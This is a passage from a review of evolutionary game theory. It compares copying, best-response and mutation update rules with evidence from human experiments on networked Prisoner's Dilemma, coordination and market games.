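A small payoff penalty for imitation can prevent either rule from winning. At T = 0.7 and S = −0.5, with a penalty of 0.02, cooperating copiers replaced defecting best responders as just described. Cooperating best responders then replaced the cooperating copiers because they did not incur the penalty. But best responders do better by defecting at these payoffs, so defection spread among them and the cycle began again. With a higher penalty, the copiers could no longer spread, and the cycle stopped.

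In this model, players acquire update rules only by copying, even when the rule is best response, so a rule cannot return once nobody uses it. A rule spreads when its users earn more than their neighbours, but a neighbour wouldn't necessarily gain by adopting it.

### Competition among copying rules

Other studies let different copying rules spread along with strategies. In *Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Cardillo, Gómez-Gardeñes and Vilone (2010) generally found more cooperation in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma when the copying rule could evolve than when it was fixed.

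In *When groups attract*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) study public goods games in which each player can belong to several groups. To revise their strategy, a player chooses one of their groups and then a member of it to copy. Each player makes these choices using one of three rules, which favour successful groups, successful individuals or both. The player copies the chosen member's rule as well as their behaviour or, with a small probability, mutates to a random combination of behaviour and rule.

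Favouring successful groups helped cooperation most. Suppose each contributor puts in 1 unit, and the total is multiplied by 3 and shared equally among four people. In a group with three contributors, each contributor earns 1.25 and the free-rider earns 2.25, for an average of 1.5. In a group with one contributor, the average is only 0.5. A player who favours successful groups will therefore tend to choose the first group, where a random member has a three in four chance of being a contributor. If the player then favours successful individuals within that group, they will tend to copy the free-rider.

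Wang and colleagues calculated the ratio of multiplier to group size above which cooperators outnumber defectors in the long run when selection is weak. In five networks of political collaboration, this threshold averaged 0.10 when players favoured successful groups and 1.21 when they favoured successful individuals. Contributors get back more than they put in once the ratio exceeds 1, so at the average threshold for favouring individuals there is no longer a dilemma. When all three rules could spread, cooperators were most likely to use the group-favouring rule. That rule loses its advantage if everyone belongs to a single group, because there is no other group to compare it with.

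None of these three rules lets a player introduce a missing behaviour or a missing rule. Mutation alone does that in the model.

In *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (Wang, 2026), players differ in how many neighbours they consult and in how much weight they give to their own current strategy, and there is no mutation. On networks where a few players have many links, cooperation did best when those players consulted more neighbours and, in many cases, gave more weight to their own strategy. If cooperators hold on to their strategy more firmly than defectors do, this difference can outweigh the payoffs when selection is weak.

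This rule is still pure copying, so it cannot produce the first cooperator. The analysis is about how likely that cooperator, once introduced, is to take over a population of defectors.

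## What people do in repeated social dilemma experiments

Researchers choose the update rule in a simulation, but in an experiment they have to infer it from the players' choices. Several teams have paid people to play Prisoner's Dilemmas on lattices and networks like those in the simulations. Most of these experiments compare players who keep the same neighbours with players who get new ones every round. If network reciprocity works among people, players with fixed neighbours should cooperate more, because only they can form lasting clusters.

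### Fixed and changing neighbours

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) divided 400 biology students at three German universities into groups of 16. Each student had four neighbours on a virtual 4 × 4 lattice whose opposite edges joined, and in each round chose either to cooperate with all four or to defect against all four. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each and two defectors 10 cents each. A defector facing a cooperator earned 40 cents, and the cooperator earned nothing. Rescaling R to 1 and P to 0 gives the game with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5 from the earlier examples. After each of the 25 rounds, students saw what they and their neighbours had done and earned.

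Neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed every round in the other 10. About 70 per cent of students cooperated in the first round under both conditions, and cooperation then declined at a similar pace. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) later compared the two conditions in more detail using the same data and found no significant difference in cooperation, in earnings or in how students revised their choices. The median student earned €15.40 with fixed neighbours and €15.00 with changing ones. Nobody cooperated in every round, and only 11 of the 400 students always defected.

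A group of 16 leaves little room for clusters, so other teams used larger lattices. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) placed 169 students in Madrid on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each, closely following Nowak and May's simulations. The students kept the same neighbours for 47 rounds, were given new ones every round for the next 60, and then had fixed neighbours again for 58. In the first part, cooperation fell from above 50 per cent and levelled off after about 25 rounds. It stayed near 20 per cent while neighbours changed, started the third part at 32 per cent, and soon fell back. Once play had settled, cooperation was about the same in all three parts.

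The largest experiment involved 1,229 people at schools in the Spanish region of Aragón. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, put 625 of them on a 25 × 25 lattice and 604 on a network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In simulations, players who copy their neighbours often cooperate more on the second kind of network, because well-connected players tend to earn more and their neighbours copy them. In the experiment, cooperation fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent on both networks, along nearly identical curves. When the same people then played with changing neighbours, cooperation was low from the start.

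In the Madrid and Aragón experiments, everyone played dozens of rounds with fixed neighbours before the neighbours began to change, so part of the low cooperation with changing neighbours may be due to experience. The German experiment does not have this problem because different students played under the two conditions.

*Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) reports a fourth experiment, run in Brussels with 144 people, mostly students, over 50 rounds. All players had fixed neighbours, but only some could see what those neighbours earned. The table gives all payoffs on the scale where R = 1 and P = 0.

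| Experiment | People | Neighbours | T | S | Cooperation late in play, fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 400 | 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | below 30% |
| Madrid | 169 | 8 | 1.43 | 0 | about 20% |
| Aragón | 1,229 | 4, or 2 to 16 | 1.43 | 0 | about 30% |
| Brussels | 144 | 4 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 30 to 40% |

Networks made little difference in a related game either. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (2011) reports that contributing to a common pool did not spread from neighbour to neighbour.

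### Why defectors look like copiers

Traulsen and colleagues first asked how many choices "imitate the best" could explain. Students in the groups with fixed neighbours made 5,760 decisions to keep or change their action. At the start, 38 per cent of decisions did not fit the rule. That share shrank by about 4 per cent of its value each round, which brings it to about 15 per cent by the end.

With only two actions, someone who chooses at random matches the copying rule half the time. If random choice caused all the mismatches, students must have chosen at random in about 76 per cent of their first revisions and 30 per cent of their last. Traulsen and colleagues simulated this mixture of copying and random choice and reproduced the observed decline in cooperation. The simulations also gave almost the same level of cooperation with fixed and changing neighbours, because so much random choice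 breaks up clusters of cooperators.

Even the 62 per cent may overstate how much students copied. Grujić and colleagues point out that defection was almost always the most successful action in a student's neighbourhood, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be copying their best neighbour. To account for this, they kept each student's sequence of actions but assigned the students new positions at random, so that any agreement with the best neighbour was a coincidence. Agreement was about 75 per cent in the real data, only slightly higher than with random positions, though the difference was statistically significant.

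In the Madrid experiment, more than 70 per cent of actions agreed with "imitate the best", which was no more than chance would produce. None of the students wrote in the final questionnaire that they had copied their most successful neighbour. Grujić and colleagues also simulated the rule on the same lattice with the same payoffs. Cooperation either died out or approached 100 per cent, but never settled near the 20 per cent they had observed.

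*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014) reexamines three lattice experiments and finds no significant evidence for "imitate the best" or for rules in which players compare payoffs with one neighbour. In *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) write that "imitate the best" remains possible only if about 30 per cent of actions are mistakes.

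### Hiding what neighbours earn

A more direct test of copying is to hide the information it requires. In an experiment in Brussels, 80 players saw their neighbours' actions and earnings after each round, while 64 saw only the actions. Cooperation started at about 50 per cent and fell to around 30 per cent within ten rounds in both conditions. The distributions of individual cooperation and earnings did not differ significantly between the conditions.

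Players responded more strongly to payoff gaps when they could see them. In Grujić and Lenaerts's regression, a player who earned as much as the neighbours changed action 29 per cent of the time. If the neighbours earned 10 points more (a player could earn at most 24 in a round), the probability rose to 35 per cent among players who could not see the gap and to 44 per cent among those who could.

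The larger response among players who saw earnings is evidence that people copy success to some extent. Grujić and Lenaerts caution that seeing a gap in earnings may instead provoke an emotional reaction. Their regression treats 7,200 decisions as independent, although they came from 144 people in nine groups, so it probably overstates how certain the effect is.

Players who could not see a gap also switched more often when it was large. They may have been reacting to something that goes along with a large gap, such as low earnings of their own. The German students switched more often when a neighbour using the other action had earned more, but this too may not all be copying. Traulsen and colleagues fitted a Fermi curve to these switches. Under this curve, a student whose neighbour had earned €0.50 more would switch about 65 per cent of the time. This is a weak response: on the scale where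 R = 1 and P = 0, it corresponds to k of about 4, or 40 times the noise in Amaral and Javarone's simulations.

Any copying that occurred did not help cooperation. Defectors usually earned more, so players who copied high earners mostly learned to defect. In another regression with the same weakness, the odds of cooperating were about 28 per cent lower among players who saw their neighbours' earnings.

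### Which way people switch

Researchers measure exploration by looking at players whose neighbours all take the same action as they do. These players have no different action to copy, so researchers count any switch as a mutation. But best response can also make such a player switch. The direction of the switch helps to tell the two apart, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma mutation is equally likely to switch a player to cooperation or to defection, while best response only switches players to defection.

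Traulsen and colleagues report the two directions separately for the groups with fixed neighbours.

| Student's situation | Cases | Share who switched | Effect of switching if neighbours don't change | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, as do all four neighbours | 45 | 28% (± 7) | Gains 40 cents | Switch |
| Defects, as do all four neighbours | 1,400 | 25% (± 1) | Loses 40 cents | Stay |

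Defectors therefore switched to cooperation about 350 times when their immediate interest was to keep defecting, which exact best response cannot explain. The logit rule does not fit well either. A logit player who cooperated among defectors 25 per cent of the time would defect among cooperators 75 per cent of the time, because the same 40 cents are at stake. If students reconsidered only in some rounds, both rates would be lower, but they would be nearly equal only if choices were so noisy that payoffs hardly mattered.

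The two rates are close to what payoff-blind mutation would produce. A switching rate of 25 per cent would mean μ = 0.5, since half of the random draws leave the strategy unchanged. That value of μ is in the range where frequent mutation sustained cooperation in Traulsen and colleagues' simulations of public goods games, although cooperation there also required punishers.

The near equality is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first row is based on about 13 switches. If students defected among cooperators partly through mutation, at the same 25 per cent rate, and partly through best response, then best response would contribute about 3 percentage points, but the data would be compatible with anything from zero to 17.

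The two rows also cover different stages of the game. With 70 per cent of students cooperating in the first round, about 40 of the 240 students would be in an all-cooperating neighbourhood by chance, so most of the 45 cases probably come from the first few rounds. The 1,400 cases come mainly from later rounds, when students explored less. A comparison at the same stage might therefore show fewer switches to defection than to cooperation, the opposite of what best response predicts. But students who had chosen to cooperate may have been less inclined than others to exploit cooperators.

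Grujić and colleagues found that exploration in the same experiment declined over time but remained substantial, with similar rates whether neighbours were fixed or changing. However, their measure combines exploration by cooperators and by defectors. Among students with fixed neighbours, 97 per cent of the cases involve defectors, so the combined rate barely reflects how often cooperators tried defection.

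The Madrid and Aragón experiments cannot provide the same test because S and P were both zero. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* (2019), which uses the Madrid data, notes that switching to cooperation costs nothing against a defector in this game. A player who switches to cooperation among defectors could therefore just be breaking a tie.

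### Reasons to cooperate among defectors

In a repeated game, people may accept a loss now to change what others do later. Someone who cooperates among defectors may be trying to get them to cooperate too. Many of the Madrid students wrote that they were trying to get a better result for everyone. Where players can choose their partners, they may also want to attract new ones. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, suggest that this is why people in changing networks respond little to their neighbours' behaviour.

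Students in the German experiment did not explore less when their neighbours were about to change, which suggests that most of their exploration was not meant as a signal to particular neighbours. However, any two students in a group of 16 still met in about a quarter of rounds, so some may have hoped to influence the group as a whole.

### Moody conditional cooperation

A conditional cooperator cooperates more when others do. In Madrid, Grujić and colleagues found that this held only for players who had cooperated in the previous round. In the final part of the experiment, such players were more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate again if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Players who had defected seldom cooperated in the next round, and became slightly less likely to do so as more neighbours cooperated. Grujić and colleagues named this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

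In the simplest form of moody conditional cooperation, a player who cooperated last time does so again with probability r + px, where x is the share of neighbours who cooperated. A player who defected last time cooperates with probability q, whatever the neighbours did. The rule is innovative, since a player can switch to an action that no neighbour uses.

Under this rule, the switches that researchers count as mutations can also be interpreted as part of the player's ordinary behaviour, with no need for a separate mutation rate. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators defects with probability 1 − r − p, and a defector surrounded by defectors cooperates with probability q. The German rates correspond to r + p = 0.72 and q = 0.25. Grujić and colleagues accordingly treat apparent mutation as at least partly intentional.

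The same probabilities determine how much cooperation a well-mixed population would sustain. If c is the share of cooperators, it settles where

c = c(r + pc) + (1 − c)q.

Suppose a cooperator with no cooperating neighbours cooperates again 40 per cent of the time, so that r = 0.4 and p = 0.32. With q = 0.25, the share of cooperators settles at about 34 per cent. The calculation does not use payoffs. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulates a mixture of committed cooperators, committed defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and finds the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

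The pattern also appeared in the other experiments. In Aragón, it appeared on both networks, and payoff gaps between neighbours did not predict what people did next. In Brussels, having cooperated in the previous round raised a player's probability of cooperating by 35 percentage points, while each cooperating neighbour raised it by less than 3 points. The player's own last action therefore had about three times as much effect as all four neighbours together.

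Some of this apparent mood could come from differences between people. Suppose that half of a population cooperates 90 per cent of the time, the other half cooperates 10 per cent of the time, and nobody reacts to earlier rounds. Someone who has just cooperated probably belongs to the first half, so people cooperate 82 per cent of the time after cooperating and only 18 per cent after defecting. Students did differ in this way in the last part of the Madrid experiment, where 69 of the 169 defected always or mostly, nine cooperated always or mostly, and 91 were conditional cooperators. Grujić and colleagues still found the moody pattern among the conditional cooperators alone, so players who always or mostly made the same choice cannot account for all of it.

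The experiments give conflicting evidence on whether the pattern is a form of reciprocity. When neighbours changed every round in Madrid, conditional cooperators who had cooperated became less likely to do so again as more of their neighbours cooperated. Grujić and colleagues conclude that people cooperate conditionally to reward or punish the same neighbours in the next round. But in the German experiment, students behaved in the same moody way with fixed and changing neighbours. One possible reason for the difference is that the Madrid students had already learned, over 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, what reciprocity could achieve.

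### When fixed neighbours seem to help

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) found in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* that fixed neighbours can sustain cooperation. The experiment varied the number of neighbours k and the ratio b/c, where b is the benefit a cooperator provides to each neighbour and c is the cooperator's own loss. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and b/c was greater than k. It declined when b/c was k or less, or when players changed neighbours.

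The German experiment does not contradict this result. A cooperator there gave up 10 cents to provide 30 cents to a neighbour, so b/c was 3, less than the number of neighbours, four. In Brussels, b/c was 5, also with four neighbours, and Grujić and Lenaerts expected 45 to 60 per cent cooperation but observed only 30 to 40. Nobody in Brussels changed neighbours, so that experiment cannot show whether the fixed lattice helped. The Aragón lattice is stronger evidence against the rule. Grujić and Lenaerts's formula gives a ratio of about 5.7 for its payoffs, again with four neighbours, yet cooperation ended up no higher than when neighbours changed.

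Hou, She and colleagues (2025), in *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration*, point out that in Rand and colleagues' experiment, players whose neighbours all used the same strategy as they did switched to cooperation more often than to defection. Switches to cooperation were also more common when b/c was greater than k, and switches to defection were more common when it was not. Under best response, these players would switch only to defection, and under payoff-blind mutation, b/c would make no difference.

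Hou and colleagues propose that people explore by trial and reflection. In their model, a player tries the other action for a while and keeps it if it earns more than the old one. Neighbours may copy the player during the trial. Suppose everyone defects and earns 0, and one player tries cooperation. At first the player loses ck, but if one neighbour joins, the player's payoff becomes b − ck, which is positive if b/c is greater than k. A player who tries defection among cooperators gains ck at first and loses b for each neighbour who follows. If b/c is greater than k, the player returns to cooperation even if only one neighbour follows.

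If players judge a trial by its first payoff alone, before any neighbour has reacted, trying defection always succeeds and trying cooperation always fails, as under best response. When Hou and colleagues lengthened the trials, players favoured cooperation more often. Exploration still made cooperation harder to sustain in most versions of the model, but it helped when trials were long and players made fewer of them while earning well.

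The model reproduces the direction of Rand and colleagues' findings, but Hou and colleagues did not try to match the actual rates. They also describe the German students as switching more often to defection, although the difference is well within the margin of error. They say these students played a game with b/c above k, but b/c was 3.

### Which learning rule produces the moody pattern

Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, asked how people might come to be moody conditional cooperators. They simulated 1,000 players with about ten neighbours each, using payoffs T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. Every player began with random values of q, p and r and revised them after each round. Cimini and Sánchez looked for a learning rule that produced stable values like those in the experiments, a similar level of cooperation and no effect of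 the network.

When players copied a neighbour's values under four rules based on payoffs, including Fermi and "imitate the best", cooperation generally depended on the network and often disappeared. Usually only one set of values survived, and it differed from run to run. Under a fifth rule, players copied a random neighbour regardless of payoffs, so chance determined which values survived. Players who adjusted their values in small steps towards a best response all ended up defecting.

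Only reinforcement learning matched the experiments. Under this rule, players repeat actions that brought satisfactory payoffs and avoid those that did not, without looking at what their neighbours do or earn. Suppose that a player aspires to 0.5 per neighbour, halfway between P and R. In this game, the player's satisfaction s is simply the payoff per neighbour minus 0.5. If the player has just cooperated after a round of defection, q changes as follows, where λ is the speed of learning:

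- if s is positive, q rises by λs(1 − q);
- if s is negative, q falls by λ|s|q.

With λ = 0.1 and q = 0.3, a cooperator with eight cooperators among ten neighbours earns 0.7 per neighbour and raises q to 0.314. If only two neighbours cooperate, the player earns −0.2 per neighbour and lowers q to 0.279. Mutual defection gives a payoff of 0, which is also disappointing, so a player who defects among defectors becomes more willing to cooperate. As with win-stay-lose-shift, dissatisfaction can bring back cooperation where nobody nearby cooperates.

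With this aspiration, cooperation settled at around 30 per cent on every network, and q, p and r clustered around values compatible with those from Madrid and Aragón. When a fifth of the population always defected, cooperation fell to 25 per cent, but the other players still learned the same values. Cooperation rose to about 50 per cent when aspirations were between R and T. When aspirations were below P, players were satisfied with mutual defection, and cooperation survived only on fixed networks.

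In their other 2014 study, Cimini and Sánchez replaced the three values with a single probability of cooperating. Reinforcement learning again sustained cooperation, at 30 to 40 per cent, whatever the network. Under best response, all players ended up defecting when S was −0.5, while some cooperation remained when S was 0, though it slowly declined. Of the forms of imitation, only copying a random neighbour was unaffected by the network. Cimini and Sánchez conclude that networks don't matter when players ignore what their neighbours earn.

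The Brussels players paid some attention to payoffs, since they reacted more strongly to payoff gaps when they could see them. Cimini and Sánchez's comparison of learning rules also builds in part of the pattern it is meant to explain, because every player starts with a rule in which the neighbours' actions matter only after the player has cooperated. Reinforcement learning explains why the values in this rule settle where they do, but not why people who have just defected pay so little attention to their neighbours. Cimini and Sánchez also did not test players who look ahead and cooperate to influence others, so their results do not rule out signalling or deliberate reciprocity.

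## What people do in coordination and market experiments

Best response fits the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments badly, but in coordination games people play a best response most of the time. Researchers can then check whether the remaining choices look like random mutation, which would be equally common in every state and in every direction.

### Two groups with different favourites

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, ran 12 sessions in Hong Kong, each with 20 students and 200 rounds. In every round, each student chose action a or b and played it against the other 19. In the first version of the game, 11 students belonged to group A and nine to group B. A match on a earned an A-player 57 points and a B-player 33, a match on b earned an A-player 43 and a B-player 67, and a mismatch earned nothing. The game has three equilibria: everyone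 chooses a, everyone chooses b, or group A chooses a and group B chooses b. After each round, students saw how many people had chosen each action and how much they had earned.

More than 92 per cent of choices were best responses to the previous round. This figure may overstate how calculating people were, because once everyone chooses a, players who repeat their last choice or follow the majority are also best-responding.

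When people deviated from their best response, they mostly chose their own group's favourite, so the deviations did not look like uniform mutation. In the first version, when a was the best response, A-players deviated from it 2 per cent of the time and B-players 21 per cent. When b was the best response, the figures were 16 per cent for A-players and 9 per cent for B-players. People also deviated less as the session went on.

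Deviations also came in runs. Players who deviated in one round deviated again in the next about half the time, compared with 3 or 4 per cent for everyone else. A few habitual deviators could account for part of this, but some students wrote afterwards that they had deviated to show the others they were unhappy with the current state.

This persistence matters for models that count simultaneous mutations. In the first version, leaving the equilibrium where everyone chooses b takes nine deviations. If all 20 players deviated independently at the average rate of 10.8 per cent, nine or more would deviate in the same round about once in 9,000 rounds. When players keep deviating once they start, the nine deviations can accumulate over several rounds. Every session reached and left more than one equilibrium, although leaving the one where each group chooses its favourite takes only three deviations.

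### Does the loss matter, or the level?

Under the logit rule, the chance of an error depends on how much the player would lose by making it, whereas in Bergin and Lipman's example it depends on how much the player already earns.

The difference between the two groups fits both ideas. When everyone chooses a, a B-player who deviates loses 33 points and an A-player loses 57, so the logit rule also predicts more deviations by B-players. But a noise level at which A-players deviate 2 per cent of the time would make B-players deviate only about 10 per cent of the time, half the rate Lim and Neary observed.

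Lim and Neary therefore estimated the effects of the two payoffs separately. Under the logit rule, raising the best response's payoff should make deviations rarer, and raising the alternative's payoff should make them more common. No session showed both effects. In the pooled data, deviations became rarer as the best response's payoff rose, mostly because of the third version of the game. The alternative's payoff had no clear effect. This pattern is closer to Bergin and Lipman's example than to the logit rule.

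The game is not well suited to separating the effect of a player's payoff level from the effect of the loss from deviating, though. For an A-player, each extra opponent who chooses a adds 3 points to the payoff from a and subtracts 2.3 from the payoff from b. Within one group and one best response, one payoff therefore always rises as the other falls, and the estimates have to rely on comparisons between groups or between equilibria. When nearly everyone has settled on one action, the alternative yields almost nothing, so a player's payoff and the loss from deviating are nearly equal.

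*A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) found that 96 per cent of choices were best responses in a similar game played on networks. People deviated less often when deviating lost them more payoff, as the logit rule predicts. How often they deviated also varied with the payoffs they had received, in a way that suggests trial and error, and some people deviated more than others. Mäs and Nax found little evidence that deviations were clustered in time, whereas they clearly were in Lim and Neary's Hong Kong experiment. Lim and Neary consider Mäs and Nax's finding about losses less robust, because payoffs took only six values in half of Mäs and Nax's treatments, compared with 80 in each of their own.

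For a two-strategy game in a well-mixed population, Mäs and Nax's result gives little reason to reject the model with a uniform mutation rate, since Blume's symmetric errors lead to the same equilibrium. Errors that depend on the level of payoff could lead to a different one. In all three versions of Lim and Neary's game, the students ended up at the equilibrium that a uniform rate would select in the long run, even though their deviations were far from uniform. But 200 rounds are too few to test a long-run prediction.

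### Deviating to ask for more

An experiment with only two actions cannot show whether people choose their deviations deliberately, because there is only one way to deviate. Hwang, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, gave players five actions. In each of five sessions, ten people in one role played 200 rounds with ten in another. Each action stood for a way of dividing a gain, and a pair earned something only if both chose the same action. Players did not know what the other role earned.

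Best responses again made up more than 90 per cent of choices. Hwang and colleagues call a deviation intentional if the player asks for more than the best response would bring. Of 1,012 deviations, 844 (83 per cent) were intentional in this sense. If people had picked among the alternatives at random, the share would have been about 62 per cent rather than 50, because they deviated most often in situations where most of the alternatives were larger demands. The share was above chance in four of the six combinations of role and best response with enough data, and close to chance in the other two.

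In all five sessions, deviations became rarer as the loss grew, but the effect was modest. An extra loss of 10 points reduced the odds of a deviation by 3 to 6 per cent.

In this game, the form of the errors does change the long-run prediction. Suppose one side could get at most 100 points and the other at most 50, and the first side gives up 2 points for every point the second gains. With uniform errors, the population spends most of its time at a division of 50 to 25, whether people deviate deliberately or not. Hwang and colleagues prove that both sides end up with the same amount, here about 33, if errors follow the logit rule and people deviate only by asking for more. The side that earns less has less to lose by holding out for more, so it is more likely to upset an unequal division.

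The sessions did not show this: only one of the five settled on the division closest to equality, and three settled on the division that maximises the product of the two payoffs. Hwang and colleagues estimate that a test of the long-run prediction would need well over 6,000 rounds. In three pilot sessions where people could see the other side's payoffs, all the groups reached the most equal division within a few rounds, probably because they already held a norm of fairness.

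### Cliques and random networks

In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) tested whether the shape of a network affects how people play a Stag Hunt. Two stag hunters earned 5 each, and two hare hunters earned 3 each. When a stag hunter met a hare hunter, the stag hunter earned 1 and the hare hunter 4. Rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, these payoffs give T = 0.5 and S = −1. Everyone had five neighbours, and hunting stag was the best response only if at least four of them hunted stag.

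In each of four sessions, 20 students played 30 rounds on each of four networks. Two networks were random, and the other two consisted of four groups of five, in which everyone had four neighbours inside the group and one outside. Students saw how many neighbours had chosen each action but not what those neighbours earned, so they could not copy the most successful neighbour.

In simulations with exact best response, the type of network made a large difference. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which type led to more stag hunting, but a rough calculation suggests that the tight groups did. If 85 per cent of players on a random network hunt stag at first, each has an 84 per cent chance of having at least four neighbours who do. The share of stag hunters therefore falls slightly at first and then faster. In a tight group where all five hunt stag, each player has four such neighbours,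 whatever players outside the group do.

The students behaved differently. More than 80 per cent hunted stag in the first round, and soon nearly all of them did. The type of network made no significant difference to how many hunted stag overall, but two of the eight networks of tight groups ended up divided, with at least one group hunting mostly hare.

A best responder would go from never hunting stag to always hunting it when the number of stag-hunting neighbours rose from three to four. The students' probability of hunting stag jumped by only 7 to 9 percentage points at this threshold. Below that threshold, each additional stag-hunting neighbour raised the probability by 12 to 16 points, and having hunted stag in the previous round raised it by 50 points or more. Students who saw two neighbours hunting hare therefore often kept hunting stag, and hare hunting did not spread. When Antonioni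 and colleagues put this behaviour into their simulations, the difference between the networks disappeared.

These results can be reconciled with the high shares of best responses in the other experiments. A student whose neighbours all hunt stag is best-responding by hunting stag too, and most rounds were like this. Students departed from best response in the rarer situations where their neighbours chose different actions from one another, and those situations determine which equilibrium a population reaches.

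Random errors did not lead players to the safer equilibrium either. Hunting hare is risk-dominant in this game, and when Antonioni and colleagues simulated best response with a 10 per cent error rate, every run, by contrast, ended with everyone hunting hare. Frey, Corten and Buskens (2012), in *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, also found that experienced players settled on the better equilibrium although it was not risk-dominant. Frey and colleagues argue that the way those players reacted when someone deviated casts doubt on the idea that noise leads people to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

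The rule people follow may depend on the network. Antonioni and colleagues describe a Stag Hunt experiment by My, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer in which best response fitted average behaviour when everyone played everyone else, but a form of imitation fitted better when people played only their two neighbours in a ring.

### Three firms in a market

Copying and best response often lead to the same action in coordination games, but to very different outcomes in a market. Suppose three firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 120 minus their total output. A firm that produces q earns q times the price.

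| How firms choose | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Best response | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| Copying the most profitable firm | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Collusion maximises the firms' joint profit, but each firm could then gain by producing more. If the other two produce 20 each, the best response is 40. When all three produce 30, no firm can gain by changing its output alone. Best responders reach 30 each if they revise one at a time, but if all three revise together, their outputs can alternate between 20 and 40 forever.

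Copying pushes output beyond 30 because all the firms sell at the same price, so whenever that price is above zero, the firm that sells the most earns the most. Suppose all three produce 30 and one of them tries 32. The price falls to 28, and this firm earns 896, down from 900. But its rivals earn only 840, so they copy it. With all three at 32, each earns 768. The next increase has the same effect, and the process continues until the price is zero.

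Copying keeps the firms at 40 each. A firm's best response is to cut its output to 20, which raises the price to 20 and earns it 400 instead of nothing. But its rivals, still producing 40, earn 800 each at that price, so they don't copy it, and it will return to 40 if it copies them.

Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, proved the general result that if firms copy successful rivals and occasionally experiment, the only long-run outcome is the one in which they behave as if they could not affect the price. In this outcome, which economists call Walrasian, the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the proof to other games, including the use of a common resource. Copying success leads firms to the worst outcome in the table, though buyers benefit, whereas it led players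 in the random-pairs stag hunt to the best equilibrium.

### What people can see

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999) and Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002) tested this result in experiments. According to Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, people in both experiments moved towards the best-response output when they had just enough information to work it out. When they could also see what their rivals produced and earned, they competed harder, even though a best responder would have no use for this extra information. Apesteguia and colleagues list several later experiments that found the same link between information and competition. Offerman's group also saw some markets end in collusion, which neither rule predicts.

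Apesteguia and colleagues ran an experiment using the three-firm market in the example. Forty-five students in London played 60 rounds in fixed groups of three, choosing outputs between 20 and 40. They did not know how payoffs depended on output, but after each round they saw what everyone in the group had produced and earned. Output averaged about 34, the most common choice was 40, and profits were about 40 per cent below the best-response level.

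The average alone is weak evidence of copying. Random choices from the available outputs would have averaged 30, the same as best response, so a modest tendency to choose high outputs is enough to produce 34. The frequent choice of 40 is stronger evidence, although 40 was also the highest output available. A desire to beat the others would also lead to high output, since the firm that produces most earns more than its rivals even when the extra output reduces its own profit.

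In eight of the 15 groups, one firm received a bonus of 50 points per round, which the others did not know about. In theory this should weaken competition among copiers. If everyone produces 40 and the firm with the bonus cuts back to 39, the price is 1. That firm earns 39 plus the bonus, or 89, while the others earn 40. The others see that it earned more and copy its lower output. Simulations predicted that profits, excluding the bonus, would be 35 to 38 per cent higher than in groups without a bonus. In the experiment, the bonus made no significant difference to output or profits. People competed as Vega Redondo's model predicts, but apparently did not copy the highest earner as mechanically as the model assumes.

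### Whom people copy

Copying does not have to lead to a price of zero. Suppose that many separate markets each contain three firms producing 30, and that one firm tries 32. Its rivals see that it earns more than they do, but a firm in another market sees it earn 896, less than its own 900, and keeps producing 30. Suppose instead that every firm in every market produces 40 and one cuts back to 38. It earns 76 while its rivals earn 80, so they ignore it, but firms in other markets earn nothing and will copy it. Firms that compare themselves across markets therefore move towards the best-response output, even though none of them calculates a best response.

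In *Imitation*, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2007) varied what people saw between rounds. Some saw the outputs and profits of their competitors, some saw those of people in the same position in other markets, and some saw both. In an earlier draft, they conclude that whom people imitate matters more than how they imitate, and report that a model based on this idea predicted the differences between the treatments well. Grujić and Lenaerts summarise the finding as evidence that people copy competitors, and do so more when the gap in payoffs is larger. They also note that other market experiments have found no sign of imitation.

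Copying may be only the first stage. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues had groups of two or three firms play for 1,200 rounds. The players again saw everyone's output and profit but did not know how the market worked. Within 50 rounds, competition had driven the price close to cost. Output began to fall after about 100 rounds, which a 60-round session would have missed, and kept falling past the best-response level until the firms were colluding.
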